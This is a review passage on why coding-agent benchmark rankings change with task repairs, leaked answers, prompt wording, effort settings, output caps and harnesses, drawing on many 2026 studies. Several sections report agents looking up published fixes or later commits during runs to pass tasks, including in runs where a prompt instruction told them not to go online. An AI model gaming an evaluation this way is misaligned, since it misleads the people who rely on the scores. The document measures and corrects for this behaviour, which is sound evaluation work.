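The maintainers of Terminal-Bench repaired their faulty tasks instead of abandoning the benchmark, so testers could run the same models before and after the repairs. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) describes the audit of version 2.0. One AI agent gathered the task files, records of earlier attempts and user complaints. A second looked for faults and drafted repairs, and a third ran the known correct solution and challenged the diagnosis. Human maintainers decided which repairs to accept.

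Version 2.1 revises 28 of the 89 tasks. In 16, the tests did not match the instructions. Twelve depended on software packages or web content that had changed since the original release, and eight had environment problems, such as too little time or memory. Some tasks had more than one fault. The table shows the five largest gains and the largest drop, averaged over all the configurations tested.

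| Task | Pass rate on version 2.0 | Pass rate on version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The first five tasks account for about 63% of the total change. Agents had often solved them correctly, but the old tests rejected their solutions. In overfull-hbox, a broken environment had left the tests with nothing to compare the output against, so they accepted wrong answers. Together, the 28 repairs add about 4 points to the average score on the whole benchmark.

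Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 configurations on both versions. Some scores rose by as much as 12 points, but the order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958. No configuration moved more than three places. However, that correlation implies that the squared rank changes sum to about 48, so moves of one or two places must have been common. A rerun would cause some of these by chance. The pool is also wide, so the result is better evidence for the broad order than for the order of close rivals.

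The gains were uneven too. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over 7 points more than the overall trend predicted and climbed three places, while GPT-5.4 in Codex gained less than predicted. The two weakest configurations lost accuracy. Buchanan and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of the repaired tasks, 19 of which are rated hard. Fairer tests on a hard task make no difference to a model that can't solve it, so the old faults had mainly held back the stronger configurations.

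A defect can also affect just one harness. Claude Code crashed in some of the original version 2.0 containers because the procps package was missing. Z.ai, which had earlier released its own repair of version 2.0, reported that fixing the environments raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Configurations that didn't need procps would have gained nothing from installing it.

Repairs can also introduce bias. Z.ai added a note to five tasks telling the agent that it could not read images directly. This would hold back a model that can, and Z.ai's models compete on the same benchmark. Version 2.1 has no changes for a particular harness. When a test was too strict because it checked a requirement missing from the instructions, the maintainers of 2.1 preferred to loosen the test, whereas Z.ai added the requirement to the instructions, which gives the agent part of the solution.

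### Answers within reach during the run

The effect of a leak depends on whether a model searches for the answer, so it can differ greatly between models. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, a study mainly about harnesses, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found later commits in the containers of SWE-bench Multilingual. The software that built the containers had removed these commits from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. Some task descriptions include a pull request number, which an agent could use to find the commit with the fix.

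Zheng and colleagues tested eight models before and after deleting the later commits, using one harness and 300 tasks. No model improved. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0, and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. These are single runs, so part of the change could be chance. Liu and Han found that rerunning the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks typically changes the outcome of about 13% of them. At that rate, a drop on 300 tasks must exceed about 4 points to be distinguishable from chance, and two models' drops must differ by about 6 points. The losses of Opus 4.7 and Kimi are therefore probably real, while Qwen's could be noise. The 6-point difference between the losses of Opus 4.7 and Qwen only just meets the threshold.

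A leak of this size can decide which model ranks first. After the cleanup, GPT-5.5 scored 78.0% on Claw-SWE-Bench's full set of 350 tasks and Opus 4.7 scored 77.1%, effectively a tie. With the later commits still available, Opus 4.7 would have scored about 84%, a clear lead unless GPT-5.5 had also gained several points from the leak.

Leaked answers can benefit other models more than Claude models. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could use the internet, and they fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models (71%) but only 4 of 445 trials with Claude models. The DeepSeek and Qwen agents passed 96% of the trials in which they fetched the fix, compared with 71% of those in which they never used the network. Liu and Han discarded all the pass rates from these runs and then blocked network access instead of relying on an instruction in the prompt.

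If looking up the fix caused the whole difference in pass rates, it added about 18 points (0.71 × 25) to the DeepSeek and Qwen scores and almost nothing to Claude's. This estimate is rough because the agents that searched may have been working on different tasks from those that did not. But an 18-point gain would have been enough to hide Opus 5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was only about 9 to 14 points in the offline runs on the 447 easier tasks.

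These results give a reason to recheck DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose 96.4% in Vals AI's repository ranking was far out of line with its command-line score. Zheng and colleagues tested it with the network blocked on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and it solved 68%, compared with 82% for Opus 4.7 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Its score was 28 points lower than in Vals AI's test, and chance in a set of 50 tasks can explain a difference of only about 13. But the harness was different and the 50 tasks may be harder than average, so this doesn't show that DeepSeek V4 Pro looked up or remembered any answers in Vals AI's test. Running it offline on all 500 tasks in Vals AI's harness would show whether online lookups had raised its score, although it could still remember fixes from training.

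## Do the wording of the prompt and the amount of thinking change the order?

Two testers can use the same valid tasks but phrase them differently or let the models think for different lengths of time. Both choices change scores, sometimes by a lot, and the size of the change can vary by model.

### One set of problems, 27 prompts

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, gave five OpenAI models the 164 problems of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. They wrote 27 prompts by combining three kinds of instruction, each at three levels:

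- Format: free-form code, or code wrapped in JSON or XML, two formats that other programs can read.
- Role: none, a developer, or a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience.
- Urgency: none, a request for care, or a production outage that could cost someone their job.

The baseline prompt has none of these instructions.

| Model | Baseline prompt | Average with JSON | Average with XML | Best of 27 prompts |
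|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 88.2% | 89.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87.2% | 88.6% | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 81.0% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.8% | 75.4% | 82.0% | 84.8% |
| o3-mini | 59.8% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 91.5% |

o3-mini, the only reasoning model of the five, comes last with the baseline prompt and first when each model gets its best prompt. The other four keep their order, but ρ between the two rankings is exactly 0. The last place is much firmer than the first. o3-mini solved 23 fewer problems than GPT-4o mini with the baseline prompt, but its best result beats GPT-4.1's by a single problem. Picking the best of 27 results also favours a model whose scores vary widely. With the same JSON prompts for everyone, o3-mini ties for first.

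Jadhav and colleagues attribute the jump to o3-mini's hidden chain of thought. They suggest the model can solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards, so a required format is a useful template rather than an extra burden. They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account well for the low baseline, because every other prompt lifted o3-mini to at least 77%, including those that only assigned a role or added urgency.

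A fault in the baseline test seems at least as likely. Without added instructions, the prompt may contain little more than the function's name and description, and o3-mini may have answered in a format that the grading software could not read. o3-mini also ran with a different temperature and output cap from the other models. Reading its failed baseline answers would show whether the code was wrong or the software could not read it.

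Among the other models, wording changed the gaps more than the order. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 0.6 to 11.6 points on all eight prompts that combined a format, a role and some urgency. Testing each instruction separately would not have predicted these results. GPT-4o mini scored 73.2% with JSON, the senior role and the request for care, but would have scored 85.4% if the separate effects had added up. The two GPT-4.1 models showed no consistent drop of this kind. All five models are old and come from one vendor, so the experiment can't show whether wording changes the order of current models from different vendors.

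### Why contest prompts are less sensitive

HumanEval prompts are short and usually state each requirement only once. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) compared them with 1,055 longer prompts from LiveCodeBench, altering both sets in three ways and testing ten models. In one HumanEval prompt, the original instruction is to insert a number between every two neighbouring elements of a list, while the altered instruction is only to insert it into the list.

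| Change to the prompt | Average effect on HumanEval | Average effect on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Typos and formatting errors | −1.5 points | −0.4 points |

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition. A contest prompt has a description, constraints, a specification of the input and output, and worked examples. These overlap, so a model can often recover a detail missing from one part by using another. On contest prompts, 30% to 50% of the models' attention (the weight they give to each part of the text) went to the input and output format and the examples, which is consistent with this explanation.

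Average scores on LiveCodeBench changed little, but results on many individual problems did change. With vaguer wording, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 64 problems that it had solved before and solved 52 that it had failed. Akli and colleagues argue that some of these gains are real. In one problem about roads between cities, the original prompt gave an upper limit on road length, and the model used a faulty shortcut. When the vaguer prompt left out the limit, the model chose a correct method.

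But those 116 changes affect 11% of the problems, close to the 12% flip rate for reruns of one SWE-agent configuration. Akli and colleagues assume that models at temperature 0 give the same answer every time, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that they don't. Many of the gains and losses could therefore be due to chance.

The order of the ten models hardly changed. Removing a requirement from the HumanEval prompts produced the largest drop in scores, but the rankings before and after had a correlation of about 0.96. Only models that started within 0.6 points of each other changed places. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both lost 9.7 points, so GPT-5-mini kept its 0.6-point lead. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5-mini went from leading Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.4 points to trailing it by 1.1 after the same change. Gaps of less than about 3 points on that benchmark could be due to chance, so the two models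 were effectively tied both times.

Tests of models from more vendors don't settle whether wording affects some models more than others. *Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues, 2026) added typos and synonyms to prompts for older models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Typos changed all four models' code by about the same amount, while synonyms changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's code the least. However, the study measured how similar the programs were, not whether they worked, so a large change in the code might have had no effect on the score.

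### Rewriting the code instead of the prompt

Most of what a model reads in a repository task is code, and programmers can write the same program in many ways. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote projects by renaming variables, swapping the branches of if-statements, and adding code that never runs, none of which changed how the projects behave. They tested four models in two harnesses, mini-swe-agent and the open-source OpenCode, on 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Each configuration attempted each task 20 times with the original code and once with each of 20 rewritten versions.

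The average pass rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, by up to 6.7 points. Six of the drops were statistically significant. Which model lost least depended on the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost the least of the four models in mini-swe-agent (0.2 points) and the most in OpenCode (5.5 points). Losses also varied by benchmark. In mini-swe-agent, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified but 6.7 on SWE-bench Pro.

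These rankings order the models by robustness rather than pass rate. With drops of this size, the rewrites could change the pass-rate order only among models that were already within about 7 points of each other. The robustness rankings may not be stable. Three tasks account for about two thirds of Opus 4.5's 6.7-point loss. The significance tests don't allow for the choice of tasks, so a different model could easily be the most robust on another set of 54 tasks.

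### What "high" effort means

OpenAI and Anthropic let users set reasoning effort to levels such as low, medium, high and max, and Google has a similar setting called thinking level. A stronger model may need less effort. According to *Exstill* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens.

Effort levels have no common unit, so "high" on one developer's scale need not mean the same amount of thinking as "high" on another's. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how some developers create the levels. Alibaba's Qwen3 stops thinking when it reaches a fixed budget. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for exceeding a token budget, and DeepSeek trained versions of V4 with different penalties for length.

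Models at the same effort setting can use very different amounts of reasoning. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of operating a computer, Gemini 3.5 Flash used about 8,800 reasoning tokens per task at "high", GPT-5.6 Sol about 1,350 and Claude Opus 5 about 550. Even at "low", Gemini used seven times as many as Opus 5 did at "high". Claude models don't always use fewer tokens, though. In the tool-use tasks of *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed about equally well at "high", but Sonnet used 4.6 times as many tokens per solved task.

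Models run at their defaults aren't all run at the same thinking setting. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) found that the default is medium for the GPT-5.6 models but high for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5. Defaults can therefore affect published rankings. For example, SWE-bench (2025) ran GPT-5 at its default of medium, which put it level with Claude Sonnet 4 and behind Claude Opus 4, but a higher setting might have changed the order.

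Some testers also define the thinking levels themselves. The leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified Mini* sets low, medium and high at 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 thinking tokens for reasoning models from vendors other than OpenAI. A Claude score marked "high" there may come from much less thinking than one at Anthropic's own "high" setting.

### Running out of room for the answer

An output cap limits the length of one response, usually including the thinking as well as the answer. A model that reaches the cap while still thinking submits no program and fails the task. Caps can differ between models in the same comparison. *FormulaCode* (2026) gave each model its own maximum, 128,000 tokens for GPT-5 and 64,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.

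If a model hits the token limit on a share o of the tasks and solves a share p of the others, its score is (1 − o) · p. Suppose model A hits the limit on 20% of the tasks and solves 70% of the others, for a score of 56%. Model B hits the limit on only 2% and solves 60% of the others, so it scores 58.8% and ranks first. If the tasks A left unfinished were no harder than the ones it finished, a higher limit could put A first.

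Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, measured how often reasoning models run out of tokens. They tested seven open-weight models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on function writing, contest problems and questions about code, with a cap of 32,000 tokens. Most models rarely reached the cap on short functions, but OpenReason-7B did so on 27.7% of them. In several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the attempts reached the cap.

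A higher cap would probably have helped few of these attempts, because 94% of them were repeating the same text in a loop. Twist and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, and some randomness might have helped end the loops. Larger models also hit the cap less often, with a sharp drop from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 32-billion one. The problem may therefore be rarer among the much larger models at the top of current leaderboards.

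Limits on thinking can help one model and hurt another. Turning thinking off lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 25 points on LiveCodeBench and by 30 on CodeContests, another set of contest problems, but OLMo3-7B did about as well or better without thinking on several benchmarks. An instruction to consider only a few key points cut the share of attempts in which Qwen3-8B hit the length limit from 21.4% to 3.6%, with similar accuracy. The same instruction lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by at least 17 points. A tester who adds such an instruction to a shared prompt could therefore change the ranking while trying to treat every model alike.

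Agents spread their thinking over many responses, so a limit on the whole run may affect them more. Epoch AI's SWE-bench runs allow 2 million tokens each, not counting cached tokens. A model that exceeds the limit must submit its work as it stands.

### The same models at different effort levels

Sun and colleagues ran eight models from 2026 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, once at each effort level. All of them used Terminus 2. Four of the models have the same set of labels:

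| Model | Thinking off | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3% | 57.3% | 64.0% | 70.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |

The order is the same at low, medium and high thinking. At xhigh, Sonnet 5 passes Terra by one task. The gaps change more than the order: Sol's lead over Luna shrinks from 27 points at low to 11 at xhigh. The main exception is with thinking off, where Sonnet 5 leads Sol by 9 points. With one run of 89 tasks, that lead is slightly too small to rule out chance.

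Across all eight models, the ranking at the high setting and the ranking at each model's top tested setting correlate at 0.81. Sonnet 5 rises from fifth to second, and Kimi K3 falls from second to fourth. But only 5.6 points separate second place from seventh at the top settings, so run-to-run variation could explain much of this change.

More thinking can also raise a score by making a model more likely to look up the answer. Sun and colleagues ran the same models on 44 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, first with the published fixes still in the projects' version histories. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of the tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After the researchers removed the histories and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1% at both settings. Sonnet 5 gained 25 points between low and xhigh with the fixes available and lost 7 without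 them.

With only 44 tasks, differences of less than about 15 points could be due to chance. Still, all eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower at their top effort settings after the leak was closed. On a leaky benchmark, the effort setting can therefore affect how often an agent looks up the answer as well as how carefully it works.

### Equal labels and equal cost

Comparing models at the same cost avoids the problem of labels that mean different things. DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks, has the data to do this. According to Epoch AI, every current entry uses mini-swe-agent and includes four runs at each effort level and the average cost. Sun and colleagues used these runs to estimate how many tasks a model would solve if it got a second attempt whenever the first failed.

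| Model | Solved at low | Cost per task at low | Solved at xhigh | Cost per task at xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | $1.69 | 79.9% | $6.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | $0.61 | 72.0% | $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | $0.03 | 70.6% | $0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | $3.81 | 64.2% | $17.61 |

Here the order depends on the effort label. Sonnet 5 ranks second at low and last at xhigh, going from 41 points ahead of Luna to 6.4 points behind. Chance could explain the 6.4-point deficit, but not the 47-point swing.

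The order changes when the models are compared at equal cost. Terra beats Luna at both low and xhigh, but Luna at xhigh costs less than Terra at low and solves twice as many tasks. Among the options in the table, Luna leads on a budget of $1 per task. At $3, Terra and Luna are effectively tied, and both are well ahead of Sol at low. At about $4, Sol leads if it makes its first attempt at low and its second at xhigh, a combination that solves 76.8% of the tasks for $3.80 per task.

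Sonnet 5 doesn't lead at any of these budgets, so the best model changes with the budget but always comes from the same vendor. The table leaves out the medium and high settings, which might be better value for some models. Its results also depend on the user being able to tell when the first attempt has failed. A vendor could change the order by changing only its prices.

Anthropic had a stronger model than Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026), which reposts the June 2026 leaderboard, lists Fable 5 at 70% with max effort, for $21.63 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 67% with xhigh effort, for $7.23. The stated margins of error are 4 and 6 points, so Fable 5's lead could be chance, but Fable 5 cost three times as much.

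Comparing models at equal token counts is a poor substitute for comparing them at equal cost. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of experimental science, Claude Opus 5.5 needed xhigh or max effort to match GPT-6 Astra's default performance. It wrote 14 to 23 times as many output tokens as Astra, but at xhigh it cost only about 1.5 times as much. A comparison at equal tokens would therefore greatly overstate Astra's cost advantage.

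Thinking is often a small part of a coding agent's cost, because the model rereads the growing conversation at every step. In the DeepSWE runs that Sun and colleagues analysed, input made up 69% to 91% of the cost and recorded reasoning at most 15%. Turning thinking off can even raise the cost. On tasks that Luna solved at every setting, it took 21.5 steps with thinking off and 5.4 at low, and the runs with thinking off cost 4.6 times as much. A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a cheaper run either. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) finds that the cheapest configuration per run on Terminal-Bench 2.0 used the model with the highest price per token.

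Comparing models at equal cost matters less when the higher-scoring model is also cheaper. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 at answering questions about code and writing tests, and cost less than either. Cost is more useful for choosing between models with similar scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI lists Qwen 3.6 Max Preview at 72.8% and GPT-5.2 Codex at 72.4%, a difference of two tasks out of 500. Qwen cost $1.57 per task and Codex cost $0.31.

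## How much does the harness change the score of a single model?

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5 solved 33.9% of the tasks in the mini-swe-agent harness and 49.6% in Codex. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested 18 pairings of models with lightweight harnesses and found that changing the harness could change a model's score by up to 44 points. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which covers everyday digital work instead of programming, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.5% of the tasks in Codex and 13.0% in Qwen Code. According to Liu and Han, Z.ai claims that its own harness, ZCode, scores 2.4 points higher than Claude Code with the same model.

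The harness may not have caused these gaps, because other things often change along with it. On a leaderboard, different teams may have submitted the two entries with different settings. Settings can also differ within one study. In *EverydayBench*, GPT-6 Sol scored 39.0% in Codex at high effort and 32.5% in Qwen Code at medium effort.

The containers can also favour one harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) cites the original Terminal-Bench 2.0 paper, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. Z.ai's container repairs, which stopped Claude Code from crashing, raised Opus 4.5's score by almost as much as that difference. If the 52.1% also came from Claude Code, a missing software package could explain nearly the whole gap. Most published comparisons rely on one run per harness, so some of the difference may be chance.

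### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han used reruns to separate the effect of a harness from chance. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. If scores from two harnesses differ no more than scores from two runs of the same harness, there is little reason to attribute the difference to the harness.

The three harnesses differ in their tools, their instructions and how they handle long conversations. mini-swe-agent offers only a command line and does nothing to shorten the conversation, so a long run can overflow the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for reading and editing files, send much longer instructions, and shorten the conversation when it grows too long. All runs had a limit of 300 steps and no internet access, but most other settings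 were each harness's own.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, which annotators had expected to take a programmer at least an hour. Four also attempted 447 of the easier ones. The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each model solved in each run.

| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 11, 10 | 15, 13 |
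| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14* | 19*, 20 | 17, 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19 | 21, 23 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 22, 19 | 20, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 23, 24 | 26, 24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27, 27 | 24, 23 | 21, 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 |

*Technical faults removed one or two tasks from these runs.

No harness is best for every model, and the three harnesses' average scores across all seven models are within 1.5 points of each other. Some apparent differences disappeared in the second run. With HY4-Preview, mini-swe-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but all three harnesses solved 24 in the second.

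Rerunning a model in the same harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, and so did switching harnesses. Changing the model while keeping the harness changed 26%. The equal rates alone don't rule out a harness effect, because gains and losses might cancel out after a rerun, while a change of harness might produce only gains or only losses. But there was no sign that either harness was consistently better at particular tasks. In 12 cases with the two Qwen models, only one of two harnesses solved the task in each of two runs. It was the same harness both times in five cases and a different one in seven.

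A test with a stronger model gave a similar flip rate. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran GPT-5.5 on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses, mini-swe-agent and Yuj. The outcome differed between the two on 12.4% of the tasks.

With only 45 tasks, Liu and Han would detect a 13-point difference about half the time, so the larger set is more useful for ruling out harness effects. The larger set allows twelve pairwise comparisons of harnesses, three for each of the four models. In eight, the 90% confidence interval excludes a difference of more than 5 points. The other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent differ by 0.2 points, and the interval excludes an average difference of more than 2 points.

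The study rules out very large harness effects in these eight cases, but an effect of 5 points could still matter in a close ranking, because many neighbouring models on a leaderboard differ by less than that.

The results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash show that a single run can be misleading, even with 445 scored tasks. In the first run, the model's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, it scored 3.4 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-swe-agent, a difference that was statistically significant even after correction for three comparisons. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

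Large changes within Claude Code also had little effect on Claude Opus 5. It solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks in each of three normal runs. Without the file-editing tools it solved 36 and 37, and without the command line it solved 34. It also solved 34 in a year-old release of Claude Code, which left thinking off by default and cost less than half as much per task.

Two smaller studies found similarly modest differences. Vats and Golev ran two models in the open-source harnesses Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark of command-line work. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 48%, 50% and 50%, and MiniMax M2.5 scored 38%, 46% and 46%. The interval for MiniMax's 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Another table in the paper counts fewer solved tasks, which would make the largest gap 10 points. The Belgian research centre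 imec tested Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash in the coding harnesses Claude Code, Codex and Pi. The scores on 64 tasks ranged from 44% to 53%, a difference of about six tasks.

### When the harness makes a large difference

The clearest loss in Liu and Han's study came from OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B. On the larger task set, the model scored 70.1% in OpenCode, 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-swe-agent. Part of the reason seems to be that OpenCode cut off responses at 32,000 tokens, sometimes while the model was still thinking, and did not ask it to continue. These cutoffs ended 34 runs, of which 33 failed, and in 32 of the 34 the model had not changed any code. Claude Code also cut off responses in 52 runs, but it told the model to continue, and only one run ended at a cutoff.

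If those 34 OpenCode runs had succeeded as often as the rest, the score would have been about 5.6 points higher. Liu and Han tested the explanation by raising the cap to 131,000 tokens on the 73 tasks where OpenCode had reached it. Successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. That would raise the score on the full set of tasks by only about 1.5 points, and the gain could be due to chance.

When 41 of the failed tasks were rerun in OpenCode with nothing changed, it solved 58.5% of them, so the original run may have hit the cap unusually often by chance. The cap probably explains some of the 8- to 9-point deficit, but how much is unclear.

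The largest difference in the other direction was with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and it has no known cause. OpenCode beat mini-swe-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks over two runs, but by less than 2 points on the larger set. The 14-point lead is also the largest of 21 comparisons on the hard tasks, and chance tends to exaggerate the largest of many differences. But the tests across all seven models suggest that OpenCode's advantage or disadvantage really does vary by model.

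#### Running out of context

A harness affects the score more when the context window is small. Lewis compared two versions of the Yuj harness using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The control version showed the model the full conversation and ended the run when the window was full. The other version shortened old tool results once the conversation filled half the window. It kept the four newest results in full and only the beginning and end of the others, cutting more from older results. It also warned the model about repeating a failing command or rereading files without making progress, and it fixed or blocked some problem commands.

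Both versions attempted the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with eight minutes per attempt.

| Context window | Solved with the full conversation | Solved with the modified harness |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

With the smallest context window, the modified harness solved 34 tasks that the control missed, and the control solved 5 that the modified harness missed. The same changes helped three other models at that window size, including Devstral, which went from 22 solved tasks to 53. The advantage disappeared when the window was large enough to fit almost every run. On 316 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the modified harness solved 72 and the control solved 31 with a window of 49,152 tokens, but with the largest window the modified harness solved 99 and the control solved 101.

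Lewis tested all the changes together, so the gain can't be credited to shortening alone. Each version also had only one run per task. At the smallest window, the modified version took about twice as many turns because the control often had to stop early. The harness makes this extra work possible, but the two versions therefore did not use equal amounts of computing.

Overflow lowered scores much less with the larger windows that Liu and Han used. With a window of 131,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B still overflowed in 11 of its 45 hard runs in mini-swe-agent. But Claude Code and OpenCode between them solved only 3 of those 11 tasks, so most of those runs would probably have failed even without overflowing.

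#### Tool calls and missing software

A model that is able to fix the code can still score badly if the harness can't parse its tool calls. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, found that SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B scored 52.6% in OpenHands but 8.4% in OpenCode. The model wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't parse, so most attempts contained no usable action.

Poor integration with the benchmark can lower scores similarly. Zheng and colleagues raised one harness's score from 19.1% to 73.4% by replacing a minimal adapter, the code that connects the harness to the benchmark, with a full one. Even one missing program can lower a score. OpenCode normally downloads its search tool on first use, which fails when a benchmark blocks internet access. Liu and Han installed the tool beforehand for their main results. Without it, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower on the hard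 tasks and about 2 points lower on the larger set.

In most of these cases, the harness kept the model from reading what it needed, running its commands or finishing its work. A tester should check failed runs for cut-off responses, full context windows and unreadable tool calls before concluding that one harness makes a model better at programming. Similar obstacles may also explain the 44-point spread in *Pairing Matters*. The paper limits its comparison of token use to "iterative configurations", which suggests that some of its harnesses did not let the model work in a loop.

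#### Turning off thinking

The value of thinking may also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned it off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's score on the hard tasks fell by 11.1 points in mini-swe-agent but rose by 2.2 in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. The two larger harnesses may supply some of the structure that the model otherwise has to work out by thinking. With thinking off, the model took more steps in Claude Code and OpenCode but fewer in mini-swe-agent.

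The evidence that a larger harness makes up for turning off thinking is weak. The drop in mini-swe-agent is barely significant, even without correcting for testing three harnesses. With HY4-Preview, turning off thinking in Claude Code lowered the score from 23 tasks to 18, which suggests that a larger harness doesn't always make up for the loss, though that drop could also be due to chance.

### Does a native harness help its own model?

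In the CAIS results on SWE-bench Pro, three GPT-5.4 models scored 4 to 15 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus 2, a generic one. Vendors can adapt a harness to their own models, which might explain the gap, but Codex could also be better for every model. To show that Codex suits GPT-5.4 models in particular, a tester has to run other vendors' models in it as well.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared native harnesses with deepagents, a harness that works with models from many vendors. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex SDK, and both also ran in deepagents. Each model-harness pair attempted 80 tasks twice, with 20 minutes per attempt. Sixty-one tasks came from private company code, and 19 were contest problems published after the models' training cutoffs.

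| Tasks | Opus 4.8, native | Opus 4.8, deepagents | GPT-5.5, native | GPT-5.5, deepagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 54.4% |
| 61 repository tasks | 37.7% | 46.7% | 41.8% | 40.2% |
| 19 contest problems | 84.2% | 60.5% | 100% | 100% |

The native harness scored 1.25 points lower than the other harness with Opus 4.8 and 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, with 95% intervals of −10.0 to +7.5 points for Opus and −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5. Either harness could still be several points better.

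Opus 4.8's total combines two opposite results, with its native harness 9.0 points behind on repository tasks and 23.7 ahead on contest problems. Randomly shuffling the repository and contest labels produced a contrast this strong only 0.3% of the time. However, Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest problems, so the pattern needs a new test with the split chosen in advance. If the pattern holds, a team that looks only at the total could reach the wrong conclusion about its own work.

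The comparison also depends on how timeouts are graded. With Opus 4.8, deepagents reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 attempts, while the native harness did so once. Arjmandi graded whatever code existed at that point, and 11 of the 32 unfinished deepagents attempts passed. An earlier design document had counted timeouts as failures. Under that rule, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 43% in deepagents, and the native harness would have led by about 6 points instead of trailing by 1.25. With GPT-5.5, the native harness would have led by about 3 points. The stricter rule seems more relevant to a developer who waits for an agent to report that it has finished.

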